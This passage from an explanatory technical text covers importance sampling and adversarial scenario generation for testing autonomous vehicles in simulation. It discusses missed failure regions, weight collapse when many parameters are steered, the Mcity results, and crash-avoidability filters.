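A search also has to keep its scenes realistic. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, limited how fast rain and cloud could change from one CARLA scene to the next and made traffic density depend on the type of road. Of the scenes their two samplers produced, 83% and 92% were high-risk, compared with 66% for random sampling. These percentages depend on how the scenes were chosen, so they don't measure the risk on a real road.

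### A second failure region

Suppose the car in the braking example has another fault. In 0.2% of encounters, a low sun dazzles its cameras in clear air, and the car crashes on a dry road. The true crash rate is then 0.125% + 0.2% = 0.325%. A sampler trained to favor fog and slippery roads might sample the dazzling sun only once in 10,000 runs. A campaign of 1,000 runs then has a 90% chance of missing it. If it does, it gives a crash rate of about 0.125%, less than half the true rate, with a reported error of only 8%.

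If one dazzled run turns up, its weight is 0.002 / 0.0001 = 20, and it alone adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average over many campaigns, but it is wrong in nearly every individual campaign.

Researchers have seen several sampling methods miss failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three failure regions, where an adaptive sampler can easily overlook the third and so give a biased estimate. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing, which looks for the single most likely failure, covered less than half of the known failures in three problems with several kinds of failure. A sampler that can represent several regions can still fail to cover them all.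 In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020), one sampler could combine several bell curves, but a single curve came to dominate during learning.

Multimodal importance sampling first looks for the regions of parameter space where failures occur. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes finding the most likely failure in each region and building a sampler that covers all of them. In *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Most, Rasch and colleagues (2023) apply methods that civil engineers use to calculate how likely a structure is to fail. One of them, the first-order reliability method, rescales the parameters to standard normal variables and searches for the failure point closest to the centre. Starting the search from different places can find different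 failure regions.

The simulation company Ansys describes such a study in *safety assessment of automated driver assistance systems*. The study varied 12 parameters of a motorway scenario with a traffic jam. Repeated searches ended at failure points with different probabilities. The engineers expected separate failure regions mainly from parameters with a few fixed values, such as the number of lanes and the direction in which the vehicle ahead pulled out. To save time, Ansys ran these searches on a fast approximate model built from 1,000 simulations and later refined. The searches could therefore miss a failure region that the model did not capture.

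An easy safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the road's own distribution, p. If a tenth of the runs come from p, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with the dazzling sun, 10,000 runs from this mixture have about a 5% chance of missing the second fault, compared with 37% for the original steered sampler. The mixture would still miss a much rarer fault.

### Weights with many parameters

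If the steered parameters are independent, the weight of a run is the product of one factor per parameter. With twenty parameters, this product can vary enormously between runs. For example, the stormy road from earlier could have 17 more parameters, all harmless, that each take an unusual value 1% of the time. A tester who doesn't know they are harmless would steer all twenty, so that each takes its unusual value in half of the runs.

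A thousand runs still contain about 125 crashes. But in a typical crash, eight or nine of the harmless parameters are unusual at once, which almost never happens on the road, so the crash has a weight close to zero. All 17 harmless parameters have normal values in 84% of crashes on the road, but in only one in 131,072 crashes in the steered runs, so the estimate from a thousand runs will almost certainly be far too low. To reduce the relative error to 8%, the tester would need about 107 million steered runs, compared with 114,000 runs with plain sampling.

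O'Kelly and colleagues kept their importance weights stable by restricting the sampler. For example, it could shift the average of each of the 404 network weights by at most 0.01. These limits probably help explain why it found only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary random sampling. The team left methods that cope better with many parameters to future work.

Newer methods try to steer fewer variables or steer them more selectively. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) learns a sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. In a pendulum test, it learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with the steps of subset simulation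 to handle several failure regions and many parameters together. For the braking example, the simplest remedy is to steer only friction, delay and visibility and draw everything else from its distribution on the road, but the tester has to know which parameters to steer.

### The tests at Mcity

Researchers at Mcity, a University of Michigan test facility, use a simulator that first reproduces ordinary traffic. It then makes some of the surrounding cars attempt dangerous manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, and importance sampling afterwards corrects the crash rate for this excess. The method builds on *dense reinforcement learning*, which trains the surrounding cars only on the moments that matter for safety.

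*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times as often as an average human driver, and passed 6 of 14 tests of basic skills. In its worst test, it hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

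The steered traffic revealed faults that nobody had specified in advance. When a vehicle edged in at a small roundabout, the car tried to plan a new path around it and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In other runs, the car took its right of way instead of yielding to aggressive drivers, and hit them.

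The simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues checked the traffic by simulating human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The types of crash also matched well. Most simulators are less well validated, but an automated car may crash in combinations of conditions that human drivers handle easily, and matching the human crash rate doesn't test whether the simulator produces those combinations as often as they occur on real roads.

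The tests also leave out all the conditions that matter in the braking example. The weather was sunny or cloudy, the speed limit was 30 mph (13 m/s), and the software received the true positions of all objects, so perception could neither fail nor cause a delay. There is also little need to steer the simulator when the car crashes every 330 miles, because ordinary simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same number of crashes would take about 33 million miles, so steering the simulator becomes essential.

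### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

If a search counts every collision as a success, it can succeed by making another vehicle swerve into the car under test at the last moment. Li and colleagues call this a false rejection and argue that it affects most tests of this kind. Besides AV-Fuzzer, they cite a method in which other vehicles started from random positions and drove at constant speed, and those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. With the tool DriveFuzz, other vehicles were at fault in 10 of 31 accidents. When reinforcement learning controlled the other vehicles, between 5.9% and 36.7% of accidents could not be blamed on the car under test.

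They recommend scenarios in which the car under test has to give way. The other vehicles can then follow the rules of the road, and the tester can calculate how difficult the situation can get before the car has no safe response.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each crash to check whether the car under test could have avoided it. Their system, CARS, keeps the other vehicle's movements the same and replaces the car under test with a model of a careful and competent driver, taken from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the collision, CARS attributes the crash to the car under test. By this standard, 88.7% of the crashes that CARS generated were avoidable, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other generators.

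The share of avoidable crashes depends on the model driver. It was 79.7% and 97.1% with two alternative models, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three. At roundabouts the main figure fell to 57.5%, partly because these models can brake but not steer away.

The braking crash shows how much such a choice can matter. At 25 m/s, with low friction and poor visibility, a driver who reacts within 0.81 seconds stops in time. If the driver model reacts faster than this, it avoids the crash, so the tester would blame the car's slow braking. If the model has a delay of 1.5 seconds, it crashes too, and the tester would call the case unavoidable. But if that slower model also reduces its speed in fog, it avoids the crash, and the tester would blame the car again.

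Testers should apply this filter when they look for faults, but not when they estimate how often the car crashes, because unavoidable crashes also hurt people. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger without assigning blame because they consider blame subjective.

### Steering the training

Developers can also train a policy more often in difficult conditions. They don't need weights if they judge the sampler only by how well the policy drives after training.

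*Active Domain Randomization* replaces uniform draws with a learned sampler. A second program classifies the robot's movements as coming from a standard simulation or an altered one. The sampler is rewarded when the two are easy to tell apart, on the assumption that a robot that behaves unusually is struggling. As the robot learns to handle one set of conditions, the sampler moves on to others.

One of the experiments resembles a simple version of the braking problem. A simulated arm had to push a puck, and the task was hardest when friction and damping were both low, because the puck kept sliding. Only a quarter of the training conditions made it slide at all. The learned sampler concentrated on the hardest of these, and the resulting policy beat one trained with uniform draws in all but one of the test regions, which lay outside the training range. So a sampler can find a difficult combination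 of two parameters without a tester pointing it out.

DR2L, a method by Niu and colleagues, starts with easy traffic and widens the range of a parameter whenever the policy drives well at the range's limit. If the policy drives badly there, the method shrinks the range. The resulting policy had no collisions in easy, medium or hard traffic, while a policy trained only in easy traffic collided in medium and hard traffic. A policy trained only in hard traffic also had no collisions but drove slightly slower than the DR2L policy.

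DR2L still draws each parameter separately, and it tests one limit at a time while the other parameters vary. In the braking example, with the ranges used earlier, a car that crashes only when the parameters are all near their worst values would pass 88% of the runs at the friction limit, 91% at the visibility limit and 96% at the delay limit. Pass rates this high could lead the algorithm to keep widening the ranges even though the car can't handle the worst values together.

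Since then, researchers have used language models to invent difficult scenarios. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *SPHINX* that many of these generators rely on general traffic knowledge or on whether the car crashed, neither of which shows why the particular policy being tested fails. For example, two braking crashes can look alike even though the software detected the obstacle late in one and overestimated the friction in the other. A generator guided only by crashes may also exploit simulator errors or keep producing the same kind of crash.

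SPHINX first examines which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain its decisions were and how steady its control was. A vision-language model turns this evidence into a diagnosis, a language model designs scenarios that target the weakness, and the policy trains on them. Do and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing generators for several driving systems. But if the diagnosis were wrong, the scenarios would miss the policy's actual weakness, and robustness in simulation doesn't show how the policy will brake on a real wet road.

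### Where the simulator is least reliable

Steering sends most of the runs into extreme conditions, where developers have the fewest measurements to check their simulator against. In the earlier simulator that sets wet-road friction at 0.55 instead of 0.4, the 125 steered runs that should end in a crash all pass. By the rule of three, the tester concludes that the car crashes in at most 2.4% of such encounters. The tester then multiplies this by their true frequency of 1 in 800 and gets at most 3 crashes per 100,000 encounters, when the true figure is 125.

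A search for the worst outcome may also report many crashes that could not happen, because it will find any conditions under which the simulated tyres lose grip unrealistically.

Steering makes the problem smaller, since engineers can repeat a few dozen of the crashes on a test track but could never repeat a million random runs. They still need ordinary driving to find dangers that the simulator leaves out. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing. All of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace tests on real roads.
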